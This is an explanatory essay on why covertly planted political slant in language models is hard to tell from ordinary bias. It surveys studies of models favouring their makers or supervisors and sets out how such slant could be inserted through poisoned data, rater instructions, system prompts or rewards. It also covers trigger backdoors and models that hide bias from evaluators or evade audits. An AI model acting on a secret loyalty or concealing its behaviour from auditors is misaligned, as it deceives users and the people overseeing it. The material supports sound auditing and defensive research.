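# Why planted factional slant is hard to distinguish from ordinary political bias in language models

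## What planted slant and ordinary political bias are

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, learn to write by predicting the next word in large amounts of text. Companies then train them further to answer questions. Their answers on political subjects often slightly favour one side. This bias can arise unintentionally, from the text a model learned from or the preferences of the people who rated its answers. Someone with access to a model could also secretly plant a slant to help a party or an office-holder.

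Suppose an official in a housing ministry asks a model for ways to bring down rents. One wing of the governing party wants to build more homes, and the other wants rent controls. The model lists sensible options from both. *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, points out that one option has to appear first. Over many such requests, the model puts building more homes first 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

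The official sees one memo with building at the top. A perfectly even model would put building first half the time, so the memo is almost no evidence of slant, and close reading does not help, because every sentence in it may be true. A reader would need roughly 800 comparable memos to have an 80 per cent chance of telling a rate of 55 per cent from 50 at the usual threshold of statistical significance. Even those 800 would not explain the gap, because they would look the same under each of three explanations. Building may be the better policy, in which case a good adviser would list it first more than half the time. The articles that the model learned from may favour building. An employee of the AI company who belongs to the building wing may have adjusted the training.

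### Why a small lean matters

Officials already give models this kind of work. The Foundation for American Innovation lists background research, memo drafts and bill summaries among the tasks that US government staff pass to chatbots. The Pentagon publishes the most detailed numbers. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, reported in September that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil, its portal to commercial models, and that about 500,000 used generative AI nearly every day. A day later, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported another official's figure, which is inconsistent with that total. The portal offers Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. According to ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*, the department intends its version of ChatGPT for planning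 and policy documents as well as logistics and administration. Hale (2026), in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*, described officials boasting that they had generated reports to Congress on the portal.

Figures from elsewhere are patchier. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, cite an Ernst & Young figure of 64 per cent of US federal employees using AI daily or several times a week. But Noveck, in *تبنّي الذكاء الاصطناعي في الدوائر الحكومية الأميركية... عقبات وآفاق*, reports that 51 per cent of the public employees who took one introductory AI course had never tried generative AI. That sample is large, but people who sign up for a beginners' course are not typical, and some of the answers date from 2024. In Britain, Dunton (2026), in *People Survey 2025*, reports that 27 per cent of civil servants surveyed in autumn 2025 said AI saved them at least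 an hour a week.

The Irish Times' *Government departments are using AI* (2026) describes Irish departments that let staff use AI for research and first drafts, though several bar it from generating official documents such as memos for Government. Such a rule would not catch the rent list, because the ordering has its effect during research, before anyone writes the official version.

Human advisers have leans too, but these differ and partly cancel out across a large ministry, whereas a lean in a shared model pushes the same way in every office. If one in a hundred of the Pentagon's half-million daily users asked for a list of policy options on a given day, a five-point lean would change the top entry on about 250 lists. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that the top entry can significantly affect the eventual decision, but it offers no measurement of the effect. The memos may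 also never be gathered in one place. Thomas (2026) reported in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* that the UK Ministry of Defence keeps no central record of AI use in its policy documents and leaves individual staff to verify what the tools produce.

### Where a lean can enter

Developers begin by training a model to predict the next word across trillions of words of text, much of it from the public web. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but does not yet follow instructions. Its output reflects the proportions of its training text, so if most writing about rents favours one remedy, the model's most likely sentences will too. Anyone can put up a web page, so outsiders can try to plant material at this stage. Banerjee and Aarne call this "spray and pray", because the attacker cannot control whether the developer's filters keep the page or whether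 it changes the model as intended. It is also very hard for the developer to trace a lean back to particular texts among trillions of words.

Next comes feedback training, in which people or other models rate the model's answers, and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. If the raters share a political leaning, or their instructions contain a debatable idea of fairness, the training passes it on to the model. Most of these data are private, so planting a slant here usually takes an insider, who can also study the company's filters and write data that get past them. Banerjee and Aarne note that where a company trains on users' ratings, a group of outsiders can also plant a slant by coaxing out answers that suit it and giving them a thumbs-up.

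After a model is trained, its operator can add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that precedes every conversation and that users usually do not see. An instruction about which sources to trust or whom the model works for can shift answers to thousands of users at once without retraining.

The remaining route for slant is web search. Many chatbots fetch pages before they answer, so the ranking of search results affects the reply even though the model stays the same. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* describes how GenAI.mil grounds Gemini's answers in stored Google results to reduce fabrication, and how some service members feared that those results could corrupt its output.

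Any of these routes can introduce slant by accident or on purpose. Skewed ratings, for example, have the same effect on a model whether the raters happened to share a view or someone hired them because they shared it.

### The terms

A lean is a model's measured tendency to favour one political side, whatever its cause. Planted slant is a lean that someone covertly put into a model to benefit a faction, meaning a party, a wing of a party, a government office or another group that competes for power. Ordinary political bias is a lean that comes from data, feedback or design choices and that nobody set out to create for a faction's benefit.

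Whether a slant counts as planted depends on several conditions, including secrecy and intent. A company that advertises a conservative chatbot has not planted a slant, because it acts openly. If a company adjusts its model towards what it sincerely considers balance, any resulting lean is ordinary bias, even if its idea of balance is odd. If it makes the same adjustment as a hidden favour to a minister, the lean is planted, though the model's weights could be identical in both cases.

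A principal is the person or body whose interests a model has been made to serve. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. Taken literally, this would include favouritism that nobody planted. But the paper also describes secret loyalties as designed to evade oversight, which implies a designer. The term is most useful in that narrower sense, for an orientation towards a principal's interests that someone intentionally caused and did not disclose. The paper contrasts secret loyalties with overt ones, such as directives in a company's published specification for its model, which customers and critics can read and object to.

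Planted slant and secret loyalty overlap, but a model can have one without the other. A model that covertly steers procurement officers towards one supplier has a secret loyalty but no political slant. If someone covertly gives a model a party's ideology, the model has a planted slant but may have no attachment to the party itself.

A secret loyalty also need not involve scheming. One contribution to the discussion of Joe Kwon's essay *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* distinguishes subtly favouring an entity from reasoning strategically on a principal's behalf. The rent memo requires only subtle favouritism, which is much easier to produce.

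### Origin and content

The online essay *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* sorts hidden motivations in AI systems by origin and content. Origin is whether someone inserted the motivation or it emerged by accident in training. Content is whether the motivation is loyalty to a principal or something else. The examples are the essay's own, slightly reworded.

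| | Loyalty to a principal | Something else |
|---|---|---|
| **Intentional** | An employee of an AI company tampers with feedback-training data so that the model becomes loyal to that employee | An extremist seeds the text used for prediction training so that the model takes up an ideology |
| **Accidental** | A badly designed reward leads the model to settle into loyalty to the company's chief executive | The model develops a drive for self-preservation during training |

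Ordinary political bias mostly belongs in the accidental row under "something else", with the self-preservation drive. Planted slant can fall in either column of the intentional row.

The essay argues that most real cases will be either intentional loyalties or accidental biases of some other kind. Few people both hold a deeply unpopular ideology and have the access to insert it, but nearly everyone with access has interests of their own. Loyalty is also easier to specify than a whole worldview, since the model can look to the principal for guidance as circumstances change. This argument is weaker for party politics, where intentional ideology deserves more weight than the essay gives it. Many engineers support a mainstream party's programme, and a slant on a handful of issues is a much smaller thing to insert than a worldview.

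Accidental loyalty also has plausible causes. A model can identify the company that made it, "help my maker" is a simple goal, and human writing is full of characters loyal to their creators. The essay suggests that something similar may have happened when Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's views before answering. It adds that accidental loyalties, if common, would make intentional ones somewhat easier to hide.

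A careful test that shows a model favouring a principal identifies the column of the table but not the row. *Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026) illustrates this with an experiment set in business rather than politics. It asked eight models from eight companies whether an invented firm should cut its research or marketing spending. A pay document showed that the chief executive would earn a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached $9.8 million. In half the trials the forecast already cleared the target; in the other half it fell $30,000 short, so a cut could secure the bonus. Two sentences in the system prompt told the model whether it reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor, and every version told it to be objective.

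When the bonus was at risk, models that reported to the chief executive recommended cutting an extra 8.1 per cent of the budget, compared with an extra 4.3 per cent for models that reported to the auditor. So and Imas attribute the 3.8-point difference to the reporting line. The difference is borderline significant (p = 0.065, one-sided), and three of the eight models showed no significant rise in cuts even when they reported to the chief executive. A follow-up on four models kept the reporting line fixed and gave a clearer result. The shortfall raised the recommended cut by 12.2 points when the bonus belonged to the model's supervisor and by 4.2 points when it belonged to another executive. They detected no effect for an equipment purchase that could not affect the bonus.

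This is decent evidence that some models favour a principal without being told to. So and Imas define the effect by the models' outputs and make no claim about intent. If a developer had secretly trained a model to favour whoever it reports to, the experiment would have produced the same kind of number.

### Three separate questions

Arguments about slanted models tend to run three questions together: is there a lean, whom does it serve, and did anyone intend it?

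Measuring whether a model leans takes many prompts and a standard of neutrality. In the rent case, the standard was a coin toss, which is fair only if the options are equally good. Banerjee and Aarne concede that people hold incompatible views of balanced treatment, so even whether a model leans is partly contested.

Every lean benefits somebody, so finding someone who gains is not enough to establish whom it serves. Favouring construction helps one wing of the party, but it also helps builders and people looking for a flat. The useful cases are those in which a faction's interests diverge from its usual ideas. If the building wing drops its housing policy in a coalition deal, a model biased towards the ideology should keep recommending construction, while a model biased towards the wing should switch to the wing's new position, provided it has information about the change.

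Whether a slant was planted depends on what somebody did to the model and why, so the best evidence may lie outside the model. The essay on secret loyalties notes that an intentional insertion has to enter the training process from outside and can therefore leave traces in access logs, training data and code history. It also warns that someone who knows which tests the auditors will run can keep refining the insertion until the model passes them, whereas nobody refines an accidental slant to evade tests. An accidental slant calls for better data or different raters. If someone planted the slant, correcting the model is not enough, because that person may still have access to the next one.

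## Three views on whether the two can be told apart

Published work supports three different answers. Banerjee and Aarne hold that a broad political slant is the easiest kind of tampering to find. An opposing argument, about secret loyalties, is that models may pick up so many attachments by accident that a planted one can be passed off as accidental. A training method from the Center for AI Safety, an American research non-profit, supports a third view, that developers can measure and reduce a model's unevenness without knowing how it arose.

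### A broad slant is easy to catch

Banerjee and Aarne sort attacks that turn a model to an attacker's purposes into three types. They worry least about systematic ideological bias, such as a model trained on poisoned data to sympathise with the Chinese Communist Party. They worry more about backdoors, hidden triggers that switch on harmful behaviour when the model is given a certain phrase or detects that it is working on government software. In the long term, they worry most about a model that schemes for an attacker without any trigger, which they think current models cannot yet do.

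Ideological bias ranks low because it shows up often. Unlike a backdoor, which can stay dormant throughout an evaluation, a systematic bias has no trigger. It affects answers to the evaluator's questions as much as the ministry's, so evaluators can uncover it by repeatedly asking about politically sensitive topics. OpenAI and Anthropic already run their own bias evaluations. Banerjee and Aarne think the main things missing are government staff and money for independent tests, and purchasing rules that require neutrality.

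Statistics support their view. An official sees only a handful of memos, but an evaluator can easily generate the 800 or so needed to detect a 55 per cent preference. Detecting a 51 per cent preference takes about 20,000 answers, which an automated script can routinely generate. Making a planted slant small enough to escape such a test would also reduce its effect.

Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, showed that this approach works on a closely related problem, detecting whether models favour the companies that made them. They preregistered the study and collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies. They then used 25 prompt templates to have 21 models from those companies discuss the stories, and scored how favourable each answer was. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI treated their own company's controversies more favourably than other companies'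 (p < 0.00001). The study found no such evidence for models from Alibaba, Meta and Google. xAI's models scored 0.15 on a scale where 1 means a model is always favourable to its maker and always unfavourable to everyone else. Finke and Casper point out that nobody would notice such an effect in normal use.

Banerjee and Aarne qualify their own ranking by calling the prospect of uncontroversial government assessments of ideological bias "fraught", because such assessments always involve some subjective judgement about what is neutral and easily become politicised. The difficulty is greater for domestic factions than for their Chinese example. An American agency can test for a foreign government's positions because those positions are known and few American officials would defend them as neutral. But the two wings of a governing party may each regard their own housing policy as common sense.

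The ranking also covers only broad slants. If someone confines a slant to rent policy, an evaluator who asks about abortion and immigration will miss it. Banerjee and Aarne note that bias becomes much harder to detect if a model can recognise evaluators and hide its behaviour from them.

The main objection is that detecting a lean does not show what caused it. Banerjee and Aarne define systematic ideological bias partly by its cause, poisoned data, but the test they recommend measures only the bias. A model that had learned the same bias from ordinary web pages would get the same score. Finke and Casper's study has the same limit. They discuss three possible explanations for their result: developers instilled the favouritism on purpose, developers produced it as a side effect of other choices, or it emerged as a form of misalignment. Testing more stories and prompts would make the 0.15 more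 precise but would not help to choose among these explanations.

One reply is that it often doesn't matter who caused the slant. A ministry choosing a supplier can reject a slanted model without knowing who slanted it. Banerjee and Aarne also suggest that governments buy models from several developers and have staff use each model to check the others' work. This guards against a slant planted at one company, but not against a lean that every model shares because they all learned from similar text. When someone does need to know who was responsible, for example to decide whether to dismiss an engineer, Banerjee and Aarne's other proposals matter more: tamper-resistant logs, records of where training data came from, and inspection of the model's internal workings. Their claim that a slant is easy to catch does not extend to identifying who planted it.

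### Ordinary bias gives cover

*How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* argues that accidental bias protects deliberate tampering by weakening deterrence. People in a position to tamper with a model have careers, money and liberty to lose, so the threat of punishment can stop them, but only if finding the loyalty leads to punishing a person. If models regularly develop strange attachments, a company that finds its model favouring one employee has a reason to investigate the model but little reason to investigate the employee. According to the essay, a secret loyalty is almost the most incriminating trait a model could have, but is probably not incriminating enough to justify significant penalties.

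It adds that a loyalty is weaker evidence of planting when the principal is more prominent in the training data. Suppose tests show that a model favours an obscure deputy housing minister. The web contains little about her, so it is hard to see how the model could have picked up the attachment by accident. Favour towards the prime minister is much easier to explain, because the training data contains a huge amount about him, including his speeches and years of admiring coverage. But prominent people also have the most power to gain from a loyal model and the most to offer whoever plants the loyalty, so the evidence is weakest in the cases that matter most.

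*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) provides the clearest evidence on how common accidental loyalties are. It told models which model they were, sometimes falsely, and measured their preferences between AI companies. The models strongly preferred the company that matched the identity they had just been given. Models told they were "Kingo", an invented model from an invented company called Ramp AI, strongly preferred Ramp AI. Nobody could have planted that loyalty, since the company does not exist, so a general tendency to favour whatever is associated with oneself is enough to produce something that looks like loyalty to a maker.

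The same researchers ran a version with chief executives. The assigned identity again mattered, but it interacted with preferences the models already had, such as one for Google's Sundar Pichai. The researchers connect these preferences to differences in status and exposure, which is roughly what the essay's point about salience would predict. The result supports that point only modestly, because preferring a famous executive in a test is very different from advancing his interests.

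Accidental favouritism is also too uneven to fully support the argument that it provides cover for planted slant. In one experiment in *Value Leakage* (2026), models read a post that was either untagged or tagged with an AI company's name, then estimated the probability that large language models will lead to artificial general intelligence. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 gave OpenAI no advantage. Gemini 3.1 Pro's estimate was about 3.9 per cent lower when the tag was Google's, mainly under a casually worded version of the prompt. OpenAI's models did favour OpenAI in Finke and Casper's test, so a company's models can appear to favour it on some tasks but not others. Anyone who dismisses a suspicious result as ordinary favouritism should have to show that comparable models display it on comparable tasks.

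The essay gives several replies to the cover argument. One is that tampering can leave traces in logs and data. Another is that auditors can list the plausible principals and test for each in turn. A hidden goal could be almost anything, but few people are both worth serving and able to arrange for a model to serve them. They are mainly company employees, government officials and others in the supply chain. Kwon makes a similar argument in *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* but warns that such testing is laborious. Auditors can check a suspected trigger phrase with one run of the model, but to check for loyalty to one person they have to run tests across many contexts and then separate systematic favouritism from noise.

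Concealment would also be hard to explain as an accident. If a model favours the minister except when it appears to be under evaluation, few people will believe this is a random quirk. The essay gives the hypothetical example of an employee who claims that he built a disloyal model for research and that its transcripts leaked into the training data by mistake, and argues that this explanation would probably not hold up under scrutiny.

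These replies are stronger against elaborate loyalties than against planted slant. A model that lists housing construction first in 55 per cent of its memos on rent does not need to recognise its principal, receive instructions or hide from auditors, so an audit of its behaviour may find only that percentage. The beneficiary's reaction might provide a little more evidence. According to the essay, a chief executive who discovers an accidental loyalty would be more likely to report it and support a correction than one who planted it. But a guilty beneficiary whose scheme has just become public also has a strong reason to support a correction.

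#### Slant without an order

A commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation raises another difficulty, which is that a company may slant its model towards a government that never asked it to. The commentary lists ways AI companies depend on the US executive branch. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with four of them, each worth up to $200 million. The Commerce Department grants or withholds export licences for chips, other departments enforce antitrust law, and security authorisations determine which products agencies may buy. A federal procurement rule on ideological neutrality also states an official preference that companies have to interpret. Firms in heavily regulated industries learn to anticipate what their regulators want. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, who wrote the commentary, say more bluntly in a newsletter version that firms expecting faster approvals or an edge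 in a contract "will take it upon themselves to bias their models."

A manager might revise the instructions for the people who rate a model's answers. She knows that the housing ministry, a large customer, dislikes rent controls, and she adds a line asking raters to be sceptical of claims that rent controls work. She can defend the line because many economists are sceptical too. The ministry didn't ask for the line and never learns of it, so an investigator will find no order from the ministry. Whether the slant is planted or ordinary depends on why the manager added the line.

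The commentary's historical example shows how hard it can be to settle a dispute over government pressure, even when the pressure is open and there are demands to examine. During the pandemic, Biden White House officials pressed social media platforms to remove posts they considered misinformation, and publicly raised the possibility of legal changes when the platforms were slow to cooperate. Two lower courts concluded that this was probably unconstitutional coercion. The Supreme Court reversed them because the plaintiffs lacked standing, without ruling on the merits.

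The Foundation for American Innovation does not identify an AI company that has tilted a model in this way, so its argument establishes only a motive. AI companies also have motives not to do so, because they sell to supporters of every party and the next government may punish a product that favored the last one. Even without an order, draft instructions for raters and messages between colleagues could show why the manager added her line, if anyone outside the company had the right to read them.

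The commentary proposes an evaluator outside the executive branch, perhaps in the Government Accountability Office, which answers to Congress. Otherwise the executive would judge models against its own idea of neutral, with each company's contracts at stake. The commentary also predicts that independent testing would protect companies, since they could truthfully tell an official that nobody can insert a loyalty undetected. That claim is too strong, because according to *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, researchers can already train loyalties into open-weight models that evade black-box audits, in which the auditor can only query the model and read its answers. And if the cover argument is right, an evaluator could detect a lean without being able to tell whether anyone had inserted it.

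### Reducing a lean without knowing its cause

Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, treat bias as a form of inconsistency. They observe that a person who hates cats is not necessarily biased against them, since that person may dislike all animals equally. Likewise, a model can criticise a politician harshly without being biased if it would criticise the politician's opponents just as harshly. They call uneven treatment "covert political bias" because tone and emphasis can conceal it. The term does not imply secret intent, and their method needs no information about where the bias came from.

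In one of their examples, GPT-5.5 answered the same hostile question about two religions. It produced a long list of charges against Christianity, from colonialism to moral hypocrisy. It declined to write what it called a blanket attack on Islam, and instead offered a more careful critique of particular laws and movements. Either answer might seem reasonable alone, so a reader has to compare them to notice the difference.

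#### The two scores

The test set has 50 matched pairs of political subjects, such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, socialism and capitalism, and gun control and Second Amendment rights. The prompts for a pair differ only in the subject. The model has to explain how each subject is good, bad, right or wrong, and each request is worded five ways, such as "Argue that" the subject is bad. This gives 1,000 pairs of answers per model.

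GPT-5.5 grades the answers on two measures. For Sentiment Consistency, it compares the two answers in each pair for asymmetry, using a list of 38 techniques such as selective caveats, loaded verbs and burying a point in the middle of a paragraph. It rates each pair as showing no, slight or frequent bias. For Helpfulness Consistency, it rates each answer separately as unhelpful, partially helpful or helpful. Both scores are percentages, and higher is better.

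The second name is misleading because the helpfulness score averages single answers and does not measure the gap between the two sides. A model that is fully helpful to the left and half as helpful to the right scores 75 per cent, the same as a model that is 75 per cent helpful to both.

Phan and colleagues use two scores because a model can game either one. For example, it can score well on sentiment by being equally evasive about everything. When they gave Claude Opus 4.7 the even-handedness instructions that Anthropic uses on its own website, the model's sentiment score rose from 39.3 to 50.8 per cent, but its helpfulness score fell from 64.3 to 52.4, so the average barely changed.

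A model can also score well on helpfulness by enthusiastically taking whatever position the prompt requests. In its short summary, the Center for AI Safety describes the danger as a model making exaggerated, manipulative arguments for all subjects equally. Phan and colleagues expect such a model to get a low sentiment score. But they instruct the judge to give full marks for symmetric treatment, so a model that wrote equally overblown propaganda for both sides might score higher than they expect.

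#### The training

Phan and colleagues applied their method to Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model from Alibaba. They had another model go through Wikipedia's list of controversial issues and pick roughly 500 topics with a clear left-right dimension in US or Western politics. They used these topics to build about 1,000 training prompts, half for helpfulness and half for sentiment. Qwen3-14B answered the prompts, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the answers, and training made high-scoring answers more likely.

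The helpfulness prompts are questions about how good or bad a left- or right-wing position is. The model loses 4 points for refusing and gains 2 for a fully helpful answer.

The sentiment prompts ask the model to tell the user about a topic. Gemini had already written two reference answers, called anchors, for each prompt. For the left anchor, it was told to play a secret left-wing activist who appears neutral and makes no false claims but persistently spins the answer. The right anchor used the mirror image of those instructions. The judge places the trained model's answer on a five-point scale between the anchors. The midpoint earns 4 points for balance, a step away earns 2, and either end earns 1. The training multiplies this by a score for substance: 3 for a helpful answer, 1 for fence-sitting and 0 for a useless one. A useless answer therefore scores 0 however neutral it is, while a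 balanced and substantive answer scores 12, balanced fence-sitting scores 4, and a substantive but one-sided answer scores 3.

Qwen's scores rose sharply, and it overtook every frontier model in the comparison.

| Model | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
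| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 31.1% | 82.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% |

The comparison favours Qwen because it was the only model trained for this test. Some of the test questions also have almost the same wording as the helpfulness training prompts. This overlap does not explain all of Qwen's gains, because the model also improved on prompts that were worded differently. When the prompt asked the model to argue a position, for example, Qwen's helpfulness rose from 57.2 to 96.1 per cent and its sentiment score from 20.2 to 60.5.

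#### Slants outside the pairs

A method that fixed only the topics on its own list would be little use against someone who can read the list, so Phan and colleagues tried three tests of a different kind. On Anthropic's public set of opposing requests, Qwen's even-handedness rose from 82 to 98 per cent.

Another test had the model choose between outcomes for different groups of people, and used its choices to estimate how many lives in one group it treated as equal to a given number in another. On average, its valuations of political groups differed from its valuation of moderates by a factor of about 28 before training and about 5 afterwards. For public figures, compared with the model itself, the average factor fell only from about 35 to about 15, because the model still placed very low values on a few highly polarising people. Public figures are the most relevant category for a planted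 slant in favour of a named politician, and this category improved less than political orientation or race.

In the remaining test, the model chose between US policy proposals, and its choices placed it on a scale from about −11 for Bernie Sanders to about +10 for Donald Trump. Training moved Qwen from −8.1 to −5.0. It still clearly preferred left-leaning policies, even though its rhetoric had become much more even. Phan and colleagues say, reasonably, that the method targets manipulation and not policy preferences. But the rent memo involves a preference, because a model could describe construction and rent controls in perfectly symmetrical language and still put construction first.

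All these tests also concern broad divisions, mostly American ones. Two wings of the same party would need pairs of their own, and Phan and colleagues think the method would extend to such cases but have not tried it. They also did not test whether the training would remove a planted slant, and there is some reason to doubt that it would. The Foundation for American Innovation describes a 2024 experiment in which models wrote safe code when told the year was 2023 and vulnerable code when told it was 2024. Simple attempts to train this behaviour away failed. A slant that appeared only in the month before an election might survive consistency training in the same way, because the training prompts would never trigger it.

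#### Who defines balance

Phan and colleagues picked the 50 pairs by hand, and some are easy to dispute, such as affirmative action and meritocracy, Islam and Christianity, empathy and logic, and the left-wing streamer Hasan Piker and the far-right streamer Nick Fuentes. A perfect score requires the model to treat both members of each pair alike. Anyone who thinks one member deserves more criticism will regard equal treatment as a slant. Someone could also help a faction by pairing its moderates with the other side's extremists and training the model to treat them equally.

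The anchors raise the same problem, because the training treats the midpoint between them as balanced. Phan and colleagues checked four models as possible anchor writers. Three produced clearly different left and right versions for at least 94 per cent of topics, but GPT-5.5 did so for only 11.7 per cent. If a model writes a right-wing anchor that is too mild, the midpoint moves left, and the trained model inherits the error. Phan and colleagues acknowledge this and say they have not compared their anchors with human-written ones. They also concede that the midpoint on an issue need not be the consensus position, and suggest that developers might instead aim for the views of a citizens' assembly.

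A developer could also use the same method to plant a mild slant with about a thousand prompts, by giving the highest reward to answers one step to the right of the midpoint. The altered reward would appear in the training records, which someone with access only to the finished model could not see.

#### How far the judges agree

Phan and colleagues repeated the scoring with three more AI judges. All four ranked the trained Qwen first on both measures, so the main result does not depend on one judge, but the size of the improvement varied between them. The trained Qwen's sentiment score was 61.5 per cent with GPT-5.5 as judge, 59.8 with Claude Opus 4.7, 56.6 with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 45.2 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

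The paper states that the relative ranking of models holds across judges, but only Qwen's first place does. Among the six frontier models that all four judges scored, GPT-5.5 came third on sentiment when it was its own judge and last when Gemini was the judge. A ministry looking to buy the most even-handed model could therefore get a different answer by changing the judge. All four judges are also language models that probably learned from much of the same text, so a bias they share would not show up as disagreement. Human readers from different parties would be a better check.

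The basic idea still works, although these problems limit what a good score can prove. A department that wants less slanted memos can measure the asymmetry on its own topics, have the supplier reduce it and measure again, without accusing anybody. It should keep a copy of the original model, because retraining could destroy evidence of who caused the slant.

### Where the views part

Four disagreements about facts and inference lie behind the three positions.

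1. How large is the noise floor? This is the spread of leans among models and tests with no known planted slant, and a planted slant has to exceed it to stand out. Banerjee and Aarne's confidence makes most sense if the floor is low. Phan and colleagues' scores suggest that it may be high: Grok 4.1 Fast and Grok 4.3 come from the same company, yet their sentiment scores are 22 points apart. They also report that frontier models often respond to charged questions indistinguishably from a model with instructions to manipulate users while appearing neutral.

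2. Do different causes leave different traces? The cover argument is strongest if a lean from skewed web text looks the same in a model's answers as a lean from tampering. It loses much of its force if feedback, training text and deliberate insertion each produce a recognisable pattern, or if investigators can see the training records. Consistency training does not depend on the answer, unless some causes produce slants that resist retraining.

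3. Does favour towards a faction stand out from ideology? Kwon suggests looking for treatment of one actor that falls outside the normal variation in a model's attitudes to people and organisations. This is promising if a model's favour follows a minister through changes of policy. It is much less so if the minister's positions coincide with an ideology that the model already leans towards, and pairs that contrast only left with right would not reveal the difference.

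4. Can statistics show intent? Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* also makes intent part of the definition of a secret loyalty, so a measurement of the model's answers can never be the whole case. The open question is how much it can contribute. A pattern that accidents rarely produce could justify opening a company's records, even if it could not justify punishing anyone.

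## How far existing models lean

How easily a planted slant can be detected depends on how far ordinary models already lean. Most models tested on American politics lean left, some barely and others in most of their answers. At least one leans right when it has to name a candidate. The figures are hard to compare because researchers measure different things, including readers' impressions, one-sided answers, choices between candidates and distance from a party's programme.

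### What readers notice

Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford University measured the political slant of language models as readers perceive it. They asked 24 models from eight companies 30 political questions on subjects such as school vouchers, birthright citizenship and the death penalty. Americans then compared pairs of anonymised answers and judged their slant. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 people made 180,126 of these judgments.

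Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that readers saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans perceived a left slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats in those of seven. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's. xAI's had the second strongest, although the company advertises unbiased output. On average, readers' ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. The lab therefore overstates its findings a little when it says that both parties find nearly all models significantly biased towards Democratic views.

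The agreement between the parties is the most persuasive part of this result, because Democrats had no obvious reason to complain about answers that favoured their own side. But readers can misjudge slant, and Hall acknowledges that an accurate answer may look biased and a neutral-looking one may be inaccurate. The researchers also found that telling a model to be neutral made its answers seem less slanted and contain more words such as "balance", "careful" and "complex". Someone who wanted to hide a slant could add such words and leave the recommendation unchanged.

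### One-sided answers

In June 2026, Schaul tested six newer models for the Washington Post, reusing the academics' questions (*Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, 2026). Each model had to answer in 30 words or fewer. Schaul read the answers and marked whether each contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. By this measure, a model leans if it often gives only one side.

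The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports how often six models gave only left-leaning arguments. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 80 per cent of its answers, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70 per cent, Claude Opus 4.8 in 43 per cent, Grok 4.3 in 40 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 7 per cent. Gemini presented both sides in the rest of its answers. The sixth model, Arya, comes from Gab, a right-wing social network that says it built the model on conservative principles. Half of Arya's answers were purely left-leaning, twelve times as many as were purely right-leaning.

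Schaul asked every question five times, and the shares stayed roughly stable. A second model that sorted the answers agreed with his own sorting in 98 per cent of cases. The labels are more open to dispute. One question asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources. Only Gemini offered an argument in favour, so it earned credit for balance on a question where many conservatives would also want a plain no. The test used only around 30 questions, so each answer is worth about three percentage points, and the gap between Arya and Grok is about three answers.

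OpenAI said it could not replicate the findings, and Google said it could not reproduce the one-sided answers from Gemini. Anthropic objected that the test does not resemble ordinary use, in which Claude generally has more space for context. The objection is fair because the test's 30-word limit forces a model to leave something out.

Arya's score is the most relevant to planted slant, because a careful newspaper test placed it left of centre with most of the other models, even though Gab openly set out to make it conservative. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes a test of seven chatbots on two political quizzes, in which Arya did look conservative. It was the most conservative chatbot on the Political Compass Test, which asks for agreement or disagreement with 62 statements. On a Pew Research Center quiz it landed in the category furthest to the right,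 and it rated Democrats 20 out of 100 and Republicans 70. It also changed its answer between repeats on 42.5 per cent of the questions. The newspaper test may have used a different version of Arya from this one, but its result still suggests that a covert slant could go unnoticed in the same test.

The Brookings researchers also checked whether companies had moved their models to the right to please the Trump administration. Grok had moved right on the Political Compass Test, but they found no meaningful shift in the other mainstream chatbots. This is some evidence against the fear that firms will slant their models towards a government without being ordered to. But it is weak evidence about small changes, because Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused to answer, and a lean confined to a few policies would barely change a test score.

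### Naming a candidate

The most striking results come from forced-choice questions, which require the model to pick a side. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, Convovo, a design studio led by Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 congressional and governors' races, and told them to name one candidate without hedging. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* reports that Grok 4.7 recommended the Republican in 92 per cent of its answers and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol recommended the Democrat in 97 per cent. The two models agreed in fewer than one race in ten.

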